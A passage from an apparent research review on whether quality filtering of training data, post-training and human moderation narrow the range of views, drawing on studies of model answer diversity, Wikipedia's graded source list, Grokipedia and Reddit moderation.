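|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons in writing before it answers | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, trained with rewards only | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Both finished assistants lost about two thirds of the variety in the base model's answers. Another measure, the effective number of distinct answers among the 16, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The assistants used at least as many different words as the base model, but their answers meant much the same thing. These figures may understate the loss, because the researchers sampled from the base model at a setting that gives less variety than the one its developers recommend.

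The choice of post-training data seems to matter a great deal. Think trained on example answers from only two other models. Instruct started from the copy of Think that had trained on those answers, then trained on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. This is some evidence that narrow training data narrows a model, although the two versions also differed in other ways. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety but was much less accurate, scoring 50% to 61% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

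Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, around 60% of the loss remained on mathematics problems, but less than 10% remained on one of the programming tests. Questions about values have no answer key, so nobody can make the same correction for them. They were also among the tasks on which Think lost the most variety, including a 78% loss on PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics.

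Even this does not show that the model takes fewer positions. Karouzos and colleagues also measured whether pairs of answers contradict each other. On PRISM, Think's answers still contradicted each other more than they agreed, while Instruct's did not. The researchers could not tell whether Think was expressing several real positions or was just inconsistent. They warn that a model could give varied answers that all take the same side, or similar-sounding answers that take different sides.

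Olmo 3 is also one of the models that Ceron and colleagues tested, and its policy positions matched its pretraining data about as well after post-training as before. Post-training may therefore concentrate a model's answers around whichever position was already the most common. If so, it would magnify the effect of a filter. Suppose, for illustration, that post-training squares the share of each view and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. With the earlier example's unfiltered shares of 70%, 25% and 5%, view C would appear in about one answer in 220 without filter X and one in 3,300 with it. The filter would then make view C 15 times rarer, compared with about three and a half times rarer without post-training. Nobody has tested whether real post-training works like this.

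Variety also falls in other comparisons of base and finished models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that, across several model families, finished models wrote substantially less varied stories beginning "Once upon a time" than base models did, and that larger instruction-trained models generally wrote less varied stories than smaller ones.

### Do different companies' models give the same answers?

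Another worry is that assistants from different companies resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical answers score 1. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, and some shared whole phrases.

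Jiang and colleagues could not determine the cause because companies keep their training methods private. They suggest the companies may share data sources or train on text generated by other models. Applying similar filters to the same public crawl could have a similar effect, but the study provides no way to separate the effect of filtering from that of similar post-training.

The similarity is also less extreme than a comparison with unrelated answers suggests. Answers to unrelated requests have a typical similarity of about 0.11, but any two answers to the same request share a subject and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined answers from 43 of the original models and selected pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between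 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, so some real convergence remains.

Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled what each metaphor compared time to. The original models compared it to a river in 90% of their answers and to a thief, the next most common choice, in 4.5%. That is a very narrow default, but the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither team has a measurement of how often people would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with paid online workers, but abandoned it as a comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the replies.

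### Are newer models narrower than older ones?

Newer models offer users a wider range of information than older ones, according to the largest study of this question, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026). We would expect the opposite if stricter filtering steadily removed views. The study tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between late 2022 and 2025, on 155 topics. Thirty topics were general, such as democracy and nuclear weapons, and the other 125 were mostly people and historical events associated with 12 countries.

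For each topic, the researchers gave every model 200 differently worded requests, such as a request for an essay. This produced 1.7 million responses in total. A language model split the responses into 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped claims that implied each other. The researchers then calculated the effective number of claims, using the formula for the effective number of views.

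A model with many rare claims needs more responses before most of them appear, so the researchers estimated how much of each model's full range they had seen and cut down the larger samples until all the models were at the same level. For comparison, they applied the same method to up to 40 web pages from a Google search on each topic. The pages covered less of their full range than the models' responses did, so the figure for search is probably too low.

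The effective number of claims rose from one generation to the next in every model family except Qwen, with the largest increases in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Every model still produced a narrower range of claims than the search results. Search averaged 3,110 effective claims per topic, 18.7% more than the 2,621 from GPT-5, the most diverse model.

Models that answered from memory scored about 940 on average. Giving them passages from the top 20 search results raised the average by about 660. Compared with medium-sized models, small models scored about 220 higher and large models about 190 lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material. Alternatively, small models may score higher because they make more varied mistakes, since the measure counts false claims as well as true ones.

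The rise over time is evidence against the idea that more filtering always means fewer views. Judging by published recipes, strict classifier-based filters spread later in this period, especially after FineWeb-Edu and DCLM appeared in 2024. If filtering were the main influence on what models say, the range of views they express should have narrowed.

But filtering was only one of many things that changed. Newer models generally trained on more text, and developers also changed their post-training. Any of these changes could have added more variety than filtering removed. Most of the developers have not published enough about their filters to compare how strictly each generation was filtered with its results, and the study included no base models. The gap between models and search is just as hard to attribute, because it could come from pages that filters discarded, from post-training, or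 from dozens of different people having written the web pages.

The score measures the variety of claims rather than the variety of positions. A model that gives 100 different arguments for nuclear deterrence and none against it would score higher than one that gives 20 on each side. More detailed answers about the Berlin Wall would raise the score even if they added no new interpretation of why it fell. The researchers also chose only topics with reasonably developed Wikipedia articles, which leaves out the obscure subjects where filtering may do the most harm.

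One of their results does suggest that the make-up of the training data matters. For eight countries, they compared the models' English answers about national topics with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of the eight, the answers covered a significantly wider range of claims from the English article than from the local-language one, and the reverse was not true for any country. Someone who asks in English about a figure from another country is therefore more likely to get English speakers' account. Filtering out other languages may contribute to this, although the language of the question probably matters too.

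### Different groups, different answers and what a model leaves unsaid

Discussions of diversity often focus on whether a model represents different groups of people, such as nationalities or political parties. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, distinguish this from the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning that a model offers. A model could draw equally on the left and the right and still leave out most of each side's arguments. It could also offer many explanations of something that has nothing to do with group membership.

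Researchers asked models questions with many correct answers. When asked to write about a famous physicist, models named only about 6% of the physicists on the relevant Wikipedia list in 100 attempts, and most often chose Einstein. When asked for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, they kept giving Euclid's, although mathematicians know at least 200. Across all the professions tested, ten models together named between 2% and 24% of the people on the corresponding lists.

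Filtering probably doesn't explain these results, because Wikipedia covers the missing physicists and quality filters tend to favour text like Wikipedia's. Models can evidently settle on a narrow set of answers even when their training data contains many others. So if a model gives a narrow range of views on a contested question by default, that is not enough to show that a filter removed the alternatives.

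Kirsten and colleagues also measured how much more a model would produce with further prompting. When given the same request ten separate times, models named between 1.9 and 4 different people on average. Asking for alternatives in follow-up questions, or telling the model which names to avoid, produced many more names from the same number of responses. For some models and tasks, ordinary requests produced only about 1% of what persistent questioning could.

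The same method could help separate the effects of filtering and post-training. If post-training has only made a view less likely to come up, persistent questioning should bring it out. If a filter has removed nearly every page that explains the view, questioning should fail with both the post-trained model and the base model. The main obstacle is that a model questioned persistently also invents answers. In the experiment with names, 71% of the names Qwen 2.5 produced were invalid. The researchers could check names against a reference list, but no such list exists for the defensible positions on a contested question, so it would be hard to tell whether the model had learned a dissenting view or made it up.

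## What have Wikipedia's sourcing rules done to accuracy and balance?

Without a direct test of how quality filters affect a model's opinions, the closest substitute is evidence from people who select text under written rules. Wikipedia's volunteer editors have argued about which sources to trust since 2001, and nearly all of their edits and arguments are public.

### The rules and the list of graded outlets

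Yang and Colavizza (2024), in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, describe three policies that govern what an article may contain:

- Verifiability: readers must be able to check that the information comes from a reliable source.
- No original research: editors may not add findings or analysis of their own.
- Neutral point of view: an article must represent, fairly and in proportion, all the significant views that reliable sources have published.

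On Wikipedia, neutrality means giving each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources, so a very rare view may get none. Editors can state as fact whatever reliable sources agree on, and attribute disputed claims to the people who make them. Under a stricter guideline for medical claims, in place since 2008, editors should prefer reviews of the research to single studies and news reports.

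In 2018 editors began recording the results of their repeated arguments about particular outlets in a table called the "perennial sources list". In *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024) counted the web domains that had each grade in March 2023.

| Grade | What it means for editors | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Normally acceptable | 184 |
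| No consensus | Editors disagree, or it depends on the use | 137 |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoided, with exceptions | 178 |
| Deprecated | Ruled out in almost all cases | 125 |
| Blacklisted | On a spam blacklist after persistent abuse | 569 |

Nearly half of these domains are listed for spam or similar abuse, which has little to do with opinion. The most disputed grade, "deprecated", began with a 2017 vote to stop using the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, as a source for facts. Editors deprecated 38 more outlets over the next four years.

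The list is mainly a feature of the English edition. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (2023) found such lists in only 12 languages, and editors were actively maintaining just six of them.

### How a rule about sources becomes a rule about views

None of these policies mentions a particular opinion. But if an article must weight views in proportion to their presence in reliable sources, the choice of which sources count as reliable determines the weights.

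Suppose 100 publications discuss a question. View A appears in 60 accepted outlets and 20 excluded ones, while view B appears in 2 accepted outlets and 18 excluded ones. B has 20% of the coverage but only 2 of the 62 accepted publications, or about 3%. The effective number of views falls from 1.65 to 1.15. The calculation is the same as for a filter that passes 75% of A and 10% of B. If only excluded outlets carried view B, its pass rate would be zero, and more coverage in those outlets would not give it any weight.

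A view in that position can still appear in an article if accepted outlets write about it. They may do so mainly to criticise it, in which case readers learn about the view from its opponents.

The rule may be intended to cause this loss. If the 18 excluded outlets all repeat the same false claim, counting them would make the article worse. The rule does harm when an accurate or defensible view appears only in outlets that editors have excluded for other reasons.

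### Did the list make articles more accurate?

In *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023) tracked two measures in the English edition from 2010 to 2020. One was the share of sentences needing a citation that lacked one, estimated with a model trained to spot such sentences. It fell by about 20 percentage points, and by the end more than 60% of the sentences that needed a citation had one. The improvement was gradual over the whole decade, so the list can't have caused most of it.

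The other measure, the share of citations to deprecated or blacklisted outlets, stayed below 1% throughout. In a random sample of 20,000 articles, it started to fall in 2018, when the list appeared, but among the 10,000 most-viewed articles the fall began in 2016.

Other results suggest that the list did change editors' behavior. Before 2018, 0.95% of articles cited at least one of the 54 outlets that editors later deprecated or blacklisted. By 2022, 0.17% did. The median citation to an outlet lasted 146 days before being removed in the year before the outlet received one of these grades, and 45 days in the year after. These lifespans leave out the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun*, another British tabloid, because editors had debated the status of both several times. The result therefore covers outlets that few editors wanted to defend.

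Baigutanova and colleagues also checked citations to 791 websites on an outside list of false, misleading and satirical news sites. The share of articles that cited any of them was 0.65% both before and after 2018. So editors removed citations to the outlets on their own list, but apparently not to doubtful outlets in general.

D'Ignazi and colleagues treated the list's introduction as a natural experiment. They trained a model to predict an outlet's grade from how editors handled links to it, such as how long the links lasted and whether registered users removed them. Using English articles on climate change, COVID-19, biology, history and media, the model correctly identified 85% of the reliable outlets and 82% of the unreliable ones. It did notably worse when they trained it on the same amount of data from before July 2018, though those edits still contained useful signals. Editors were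 already treating many outlets roughly as the list would later grade them, and their behaviour matched the grades more closely afterwards. But the grades date from 2023, and outlets' reputations change, so recent edits might have matched them better even without a list.

All of these measures except the first depend on editors' own grades or on similar lists of websites. They show that editors followed the list, but not that articles contain fewer false statements. Baigutanova and colleagues did not check whether the cited sources supported the claims.

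A direct test would be to have experts count the errors in articles from before and after 2018. In an informal test in 2005, experts found about as many errors in Wikipedia as in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, according to *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia. Wikipedia was therefore already fairly accurate, at least on the subjects tested, long before the list existed.

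### The political lean of the sources

Yang and Colavizza took more than 29 million citations from English Wikipedia as of May 2020 and found political scores for the outlets behind 4.9 million of them. An outlet's score is based on how its Facebook followers describe their politics, and ranges from −2 (all very liberal) to 2 (all very conservative). The average citation scored −0.51, about halfway between moderate and liberal, and the lean was similar across the four broad subject areas they compared.

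One possible explanation is that editors choose reliable outlets, and reliable outlets happen to have liberal readers. To test this, Yang and Colavizza added reliability ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and estimated how an outlet's rating related to its political score, holding the article's subject constant.

| Reliability rating | Political score compared with "mostly factual" outlets |
|---|---|
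| Very high | 0.16 more conservative |
| High | 0.09 more liberal |
| Mixed | 0.20 more liberal |
| Low | 0.09 more conservative |
| Very low | 0.07 more conservative |

The "mostly factual" outlets scored about −0.56, so every group leaned liberal. The most reliable outlets were the least liberal, the opposite of what we would expect if a preference for reliability explained the lean. The most liberal group has mixed reliability, possibly because of *The Guardian*, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates as mixed and which accounts for more than half of the citations to very liberal outlets. When Yang and Colavizza left out YouTube, which has a low rating, the conservative tilt of low-rated outlets disappeared. Reliability and subject together explained less than 5% of the variation in scores.

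The lean is real but hard to interpret. The scores reflect the politics of an outlet's readers, not of its articles, and a citation to *The Guardian* for a football result carries no political view. Yang and Colavizza had no comparable figure for the news as a whole, so editors who picked articles at random might have produced a similar lean. Because all the citations come from one date, they can't show whether the 2018 list made the lean stronger.

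Studies of the articles' wording have mixed results. Greenstein and Zhu (2012), whose work Yang and Colavizza summarise, counted politically loaded phrases and found a liberal slant in Wikipedia's early years that shrank over time. They took this as evidence that an article becomes more neutral as more people contribute. Later work by David Rozado, cited in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), found a mild to moderate tendency to describe right-of-centre public figures more negatively than left-of-centre ones.

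### Which editors stayed

The mix of editors may matter as much as the number. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* reports that Shi and colleagues (2019) found that articles on contentious topics tend to become better when their editors are more ideologically polarised. This correlation suggests that disagreement between editors can improve an article, though well-known disputes may simply attract more skilled editors.

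On some subjects, Wikipedia's articles now present much less disagreement than they once did. In Wikipedia's early years, its article on homeopathy described what supporters and critics each believed. By 2020, its first line called homeopathy pseudoscientific. Among 63 articles on pseudoscience, conspiracy theories and political extremism, many opening sections also came to reject claims they had once presented as open, and none moved the other way.

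The articles changed after the mix of editors changed. Early rulings and votes mostly went against editors who wanted more room for fringe claims or weaker sources. Some of them were banned for breaking the rules, others lost interest and left, and a few adapted. Their opponents then had more votes and more experience in the next dispute, so the losing side kept shrinking. Earlier discussions had not led to a ban on the *Daily Mail* or similar papers. A vote to ban the *Daily Mail* succeeded in 2017, after many of the editors who used to block such proposals had gone.

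The written policies did not make this outcome inevitable. The Croatian edition has the same core policies, yet it gave credence to pseudohistory.

The change made Wikipedia's coverage of homeopathy more accurate, because homeopathy's central claims are false. The effect on balance is harder to judge. The camp that shrank included both defenders of pseudoscience and conservative editors, and losing the conservative editors may have left Wikipedia with fewer of the mixed teams that seem to write better articles.

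### The case for abolishing the list

Larry Sanger co-founded Wikipedia, drafted its original neutrality policy and later became one of its leading critics. In *Abolish source blacklists*, he proposes that editors drop the source blacklist, cite a much wider range of outlets and attribute controversial claims to whoever makes them.

In a companion essay, *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Sanger points out that people with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable. He argues that if editors settle that question before they consider neutrality, the articles will reflect their answer. He considers that answer partisan because editors grade *The New York Times*, CNN and *Mother Jones* as generally reliable, grade the *New York Post* and *The Federalist* as generally unreliable, and have deprecated Breitbart and *The Epoch Times*.

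Sanger says the rules keep accurate stories that only excluded outlets report out of Wikipedia until mainstream outlets confirm them, which can take years. He says the rules also leave conservative, libertarian and religious opinion out of articles where it matters, and that conservative editors give up because they can't add information they consider legitimate.

The usual reply is that some outlets make many more errors than others, and an editor who cites a careless outlet brings its errors into the encyclopedia. Attributing an error to its source still leaves it in the article for readers to judge, and few of them check. Baigutanova and colleagues cite research which found that only 0.3% of visitors to a page click on a citation.

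Sanger's examples are also all stories he believes turned out to be true or reasonable. A fair account would include the false stories that the list kept out from the same outlets, and neither side has counted both. When Wikipedia excludes an outlet, it loses only the accurate reporting that accepted outlets publish late or never, and they carry most of the same news.

But the reply holds only if the grades track accuracy, and there is little evidence that they do. D'Ignazi and colleagues compared the grades with credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which Wikipedia's editors grade as generally unreliable, and found only weak agreement. The ratings covered 272 of the 1,156 outlets on Wikipedia's list.

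Sanger also argues that the list is binding in practice, although it is not official policy, but this is only partly right. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) examined more than 800,000 Wikipedia articles and found that 22% cite at least one "generally unreliable" outlet, while only 0.6% cite a blacklisted one.

### The origin of COVID-19

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows how the rules work on an open question. The virus may have passed from animals to people or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, where the outbreak began. Citing a 2021 report by the news site CNET, Sanger writes that some Wikipedia articles at first left out the laboratory explanation and others called it a conspiracy theory. By 2021 scientists were discussing it in mainstream publications. In June 2025, Wikipedia's article on the virus's origin still described transmission through another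 animal as most likely and the laboratory explanation as "not supported by evidence".

The sourcing rules could produce this result even if no editor wanted to suppress the idea. If editors treat the origin of a virus as a medical question, the stricter guideline gives most weight to reviews in scientific journals and little to journalists' investigations or individual scientists' arguments. If accepted newspapers call an idea a conspiracy theory, an article can repeat the label as fact. When scientists change their minds, the article can reflect the change only after it appears in journals and newspapers that editors accept.

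Because the origin of COVID-19 is unknown, nobody can say whether Wikipedia's sourcing rules kept out a true claim or a false one. A better test is whether Wikipedia's wording matched the range of informed opinion at the time. Calling the laboratory leak a conspiracy theory failed that test once scientists were seriously debating it.

The 2025 wording is harder to assess. It leaves some room for doubt by calling the animal explanation "most likely", but it rules out a laboratory leak almost entirely by calling it "not supported by evidence". Sanger writes that many mainstream scientists now consider a laboratory leak the most likely explanation, but he cites no survey of them. Without one, it is hard to say how much weight a proportionate article should give that explanation. His complaint that Wikipedia does not report the controversy at all goes too far, because the article does mention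 the laboratory explanation, though only to reject it.

### What happened when an encyclopedia relaxed the rules

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok language model, presenting it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. About 56% of its first articles were adapted from Wikipedia's, and Grok rewrote the rest more freely. Triedman and Mantzarlis used Wikipedia's grades to compare almost all of Grokipedia's first articles with the matching Wikipedia articles.

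| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to generally reliable outlets | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to generally unreliable outlets | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted outlets | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Grokipedia's articles cite about twice as many sources as Wikipedia's, which accounts for part of the difference in the last row. Using Wikipedia's grades also favours Wikipedia, but a separate set of expert ratings gave a similar result: 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 21% of Grokipedia's went to outlets that scored at least 0.6 out of 1. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sources the two encyclopedias cite.

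Grokipedia's looser approach to sourcing brought in good sources as well as bad ones. Academic sites make up 19 of the 100 domains it cites most, compared with two of Wikipedia's top 100. Grokipedia also cites social media more often. It cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

*LLMpedia* (2026) reports a check of claims in Grokipedia's articles on the 1,000 topics most edited on Wikipedia. Judged against web sources, 73% of the claims were true, 1.7% were false and 25% couldn't be verified. The figures for LLMpedia, another encyclopedia generated by a language model, were 76%, 0.7% and 23%. Machine authorship therefore doesn't fully explain Grokipedia's errors, though the two encyclopedias differ in more than their sources. The comparison gives no error rate for Wikipedia.

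In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), Bill Adair, who created the fact-checking site PolitiFact, compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's articles about his own career. He counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600 words and none in Wikipedia's 700. He also noted that Wikipedia's article contained no criticism of his work, and thought that Grokipedia often adds context and balance that Wikipedia lacks. Although this is one person's experience, it fits the idea that strict sourcing avoids errors but leaves things out.

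Vlahos and colleagues asked four language models to rate the neutrality of Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's, and even Grok found slightly more bias in Grokipedia. Most of the biased articles in both were too favourable to their subjects. Grokipedia favoured politicians from economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia favoured those from parties that support gay rights and immigration.

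A party's ideology and the choice of judging model together explained 22% of the variation in the ratings of Grokipedia's articles and 6% for Wikipedia's. But Claude rated 25% of articles as neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% as neutral. Vlahos and colleagues did not compare the ratings with human judgements.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compares Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, the Grokipedia article seems to have a more conservative author than the Wikipedia article does. The same is true for only about half of Democrats. This is because, in both encyclopedias, the more conservative a politician's voting record, the more conservative the article's author seems, and this relationship is about twice as steep in Grokipedia. Its articles on the most liberal politicians therefore lean further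 left than Wikipedia's.

So Grokipedia as a whole covers a wider political range, but a reader of any one biography may get a more one-sided account. Grokipedia also takes sides despite its looser sourcing. Triedman and Mantzarlis point to its article on American media bias, which states as fact that major news outlets have a left-liberal slant.

Grokipedia is not a fair test of Sanger's proposal. The proposal depends on attributing claims and describing how different groups regard a source, but Grokipedia cites InfoWars without any warning about its reliability. Grokipedia also differs from Wikipedia in its author, owner and editing process, so these studies can't separate the effect of its sources from the effects of those other differences. They do show that an encyclopedia can drop the source grades without becoming more neutral.

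### What carries over to quality filters

Developers use Wikipedia to build quality filters. When a filter's examples of good text are pages that Wikipedia cites, as they were for the first LLaMA model, the editors' grades of sources can influence the filter. Editors rarely cite deprecated outlets, so few pages from those outlets are among the examples.

This influence is probably weak, because classifiers usually score a page by its wording, not its publisher. A page from a deprecated newspaper would often pass if it read like one from an accepted newspaper.

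A filter can let through text that has Wikipedia's style but doesn't meet its standards. *LLMpedia* measured how closely the vocabulary of two machine-written encyclopedias, Grokipedia and LLMpedia, matched Wikipedia's, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Grokipedia scored 0.49 and LLMpedia 0.26, although Grokipedia had more than twice LLMpedia's rate of false claims. Since classifiers already tend to favour Wikipedia's style, a filter with Wikipedia as its reference set might well rate the less accurate encyclopedia higher.

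The largest difference between editors and filters is that editors can ask whether a source is good enough for one particular claim, while a filter gives the whole page one score, whatever claim a model might later learn from it. Editors grade ResearchGate, a site where scientists share papers, as generally unreliable because anyone can post there. But D'Ignazi and colleagues found that editors treat it much like a reliable source, perhaps because it hosts free copies of peer-reviewed articles.

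Editors also explain their decisions in public, and anyone can ask them to reconsider. Grokipedia shows what can happen without a working process for corrections. Researchers quoted on Masnick and Moody's site Techdirt found that Grokipedia had largely stopped accepting updates in April 2026. When the researchers checked, requests to mention SpaceX's June 12 stock market listing were still pending. Adair reports that updates resumed in late September.

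Wikipedia's critics can object to a decision, although their chances of changing it fall as the editors who agree with them leave. People whose pages a training-data filter rejects usually don't know about it and have nowhere to object, though the developer can change the filter before training the next model.

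## What does moderation do to dissent on expert forums?

People on discussion forums judge each contribution directly, whereas Wikipedia's editors mostly argue about which outlets to trust. Moderators delete posts that break a forum's rules, and readers vote posts up or down. Developers have used these judgements to choose training text. Some newer systems publish a contribution only if people who usually disagree with each other approve it.

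Moderators may delete a post for its conduct (such as an insult), for lacking evidence or for its position. Only the last ground targets dissent directly, but the other two also reduce it if dissenters are ruder or have fewer sources to cite. Voting favours the posts that most voters like, and a rule that requires opposing sides to agree holds back any post that one side rejects.

### Deleting answers that lack evidence

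AskHistorians is a section of Reddit where people who know history answer questions from the public. According to *Towards Intersectional Moderation* (2023), the forum's strict rules date from a time when Holocaust denial and other myths were getting upvotes. Answers must be original, detailed and consistent with good historical practice, and writers must give sources if asked. Moderators delete jokes, anecdotes and speculation.

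In *I run the world's largest historical outreach project*, Gilbert (2020) interviewed moderators and members and studied every comment in one popular thread, including the deleted ones. Only 39 of the 723 comments stayed up, but most of the deleted ones took no position on history. When a moderator counted partway through, 534 of 594 comments were questions or complaints about the deletions. Most of the other 60 were one-liners, and a few were longer, speculative answers.

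The thread was about photographs of women in a wartime sex show for soldiers, and the historian who answered thought the women had probably been under duress. Moderators deleted a comment saying that women can do such work out of greed. But the historian debated with users who doubted that consent was an issue, one of whom eventually conceded. Moderators therefore seem to have tolerated the position when people argued for it seriously.

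In Community Signal's *No Room for Holocaust Deniers*, a moderator justifies an outright ban on Holocaust denial by saying that deniers post in bad faith. That reason is about conduct, but the ban applies to a position. Because Holocaust denial is false, banning it does not remove a dissenting view in the sense used here. The same reasoning would be riskier on a contested question, where moderators could easily mistake an opponent's persistence for bad faith.

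A minority interpretation can meet the forum's standard if published scholarship supports it, but a hunch without sources can't, even if it is correct. Gilbert did not measure how accurate the surviving answers were or how many interpretations they covered. Her evidence of narrowing is mostly about which subjects the forum covers. A former moderator tried to recruit experts on Africa and South Asia and largely failed. He thought this was because members rarely ask about those regions and give such questions fewer upvotes. An African reader said the negative wording of many questions put them off answering.

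In the forum's own survey, 91.6% of respondents thought the moderators' efforts were about right, but people who had left in frustration were unlikely to respond.

### Who keeps posting?

Strict rules could also silence people before they write anything. Matias (2016), in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, tested this on r/science, a Reddit forum that then had 13.5 million subscribers. Its moderators had deleted about 52% of newcomers' comments in the month before the trial. For 29 days, software posted the rules at the top of discussions chosen at random from a total of 2,190. Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* gives the wording, which warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice, but didn't single out any position for removal.

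Without the message, 52.5% of newcomers' comments complied with the rules. The message raised compliance by about 8 percentage points and the number of newcomers' comments by 70%. For every 100 comments without the message, there would be 170 with it, and moderators would delete about 66 instead of about 48. Clear rules therefore drew more people in, even though moderators probably deleted more comments in total. Matias measured participation and compliance, not opinions, so the newcomers' views could have been either more or less varied.

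ChangeMyView, another Reddit forum, invites people to post an opinion and asks others to argue against it. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan et al., 2019) reports that the forum's moderators deleted 22,788 of 4.2 million comments, or about 0.5%. They delete comments that are hostile, lack substance or fail to challenge the original post. The last rule protects disagreement, at least with the original poster.

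Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether deleting a comment changes its author's behaviour. They studied people who broke a rule and then commented again before moderators deleted the offending comment. They compared that later comment with the same person's next one after the deletion, and used people whose deletion came slightly later as a control group. They chose this design because someone who has just lost their temper may calm down even without a deletion. Deletion made people less likely to break the rules again, but the researchers found no evidence that it made them less toxic or more persuasive.

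People who had a comment deleted were also somewhat more likely to leave the forum than other members, after accounting for how active they had been. The researchers did not record anyone's views and couldn't tell whether those who left would have been useful or disruptive.

The tone of a discussion can also keep people quiet. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) randomly assigned 520 Americans to six private Reddit groups to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. Those who found the discussions toxic or disrespectful were more likely to post nothing. Two of the groups received reminders to stay civil, which had no detectable effect on toxicity or on how evenly members took part. If dissenters meet more hostility than others, they could stop posting on unmoderated forums too.

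### Do moderators delete views they oppose?

There is direct evidence that some moderators remove opposing views. Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, estimated the political leanings of Reddit users and moderators, using deleted comments from 1.2 million users. Huang told Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, that moderators in more than a hundred communities were more likely to delete comments from the opposite political side, and that the bias is not limited to one side. However, users might also be ruder in communities hostile to their views, which would lead to more deletions even under neutral rules.

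In the experiments reported in *Censoring Political Opposition Online*, Ashokkumar, Talaifar and colleagues controlled what the comments said. They recruited supporters and opponents of abortion rights and later asked them to help moderate what they believed was a real blog. In the first study, 223 people deleted 25.6% of the comments that opposed their position and 20.4% of those that agreed with it. People who identified strongly with the cause deleted 29.6% of opposing comments and 15.8% of agreeing ones, while those with a weak attachment treated both sides almost equally. The comments were not equally offensive on both sides, but later studies varied offensiveness deliberately, and the bias remained even for courteous comments.

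One such decision shifts the balance of views modestly. If 20% of comments oppose the moderators, the average deletion rates would reduce that share to about 19%, and the rates among strongly attached participants would reduce it to about 17%. The loss would grow if people whose comments were deleted stopped posting. The participants were ordinary internet users, not experienced moderators applying a sourcing standard.

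Moderators could also use their power to hide criticism of themselves. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) examined 263,657 deleted posts and comments from 100 Reddit communities. In the average community, moderators deleted 102 items that did not mention them for every one that did. This is only weak evidence against such hiding without knowing how many of the surviving comments mentioned moderators, but it does suggest that the AskHistorians thread, where most deleted comments were about moderation, was unusual.

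### Votes, closed questions and conformity

On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, readers vote on questions and answers. Experienced users can also close a question to new answers, for example because it repeats an earlier one or invites opinions instead of facts. Closing a question for inviting opinions can keep a whole contested question off the site, though it doesn't favour either side.

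Votes are linked to how people later take part in a forum. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a study which found that the more downvotes a Stack Exchange user received on a question, the lower their later questions scored. In Oswald and colleagues' experiment, people whose comments had received upvotes went on to comment more, although this is a correlation. Neither result concerns opinions directly, but *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) cites research which found that Reddit users who deliberately engage with opposing views get fewer upvotes in their home communities. In the paper's own study of a forum about Brexit, the users who stayed longest were the most resistant to changing their minds.

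AskHistorians moderators distrust votes because most voters lack the expertise to judge an answer, votes reflect voters' biases, and early answers collect more votes whatever their quality. One expert told Gilbert that a couple of times in the past year he had reached a question several hours after it was posted and found a mediocre answer that already had 30 or 40 upvotes, while only 8 or 10 people saw his own.

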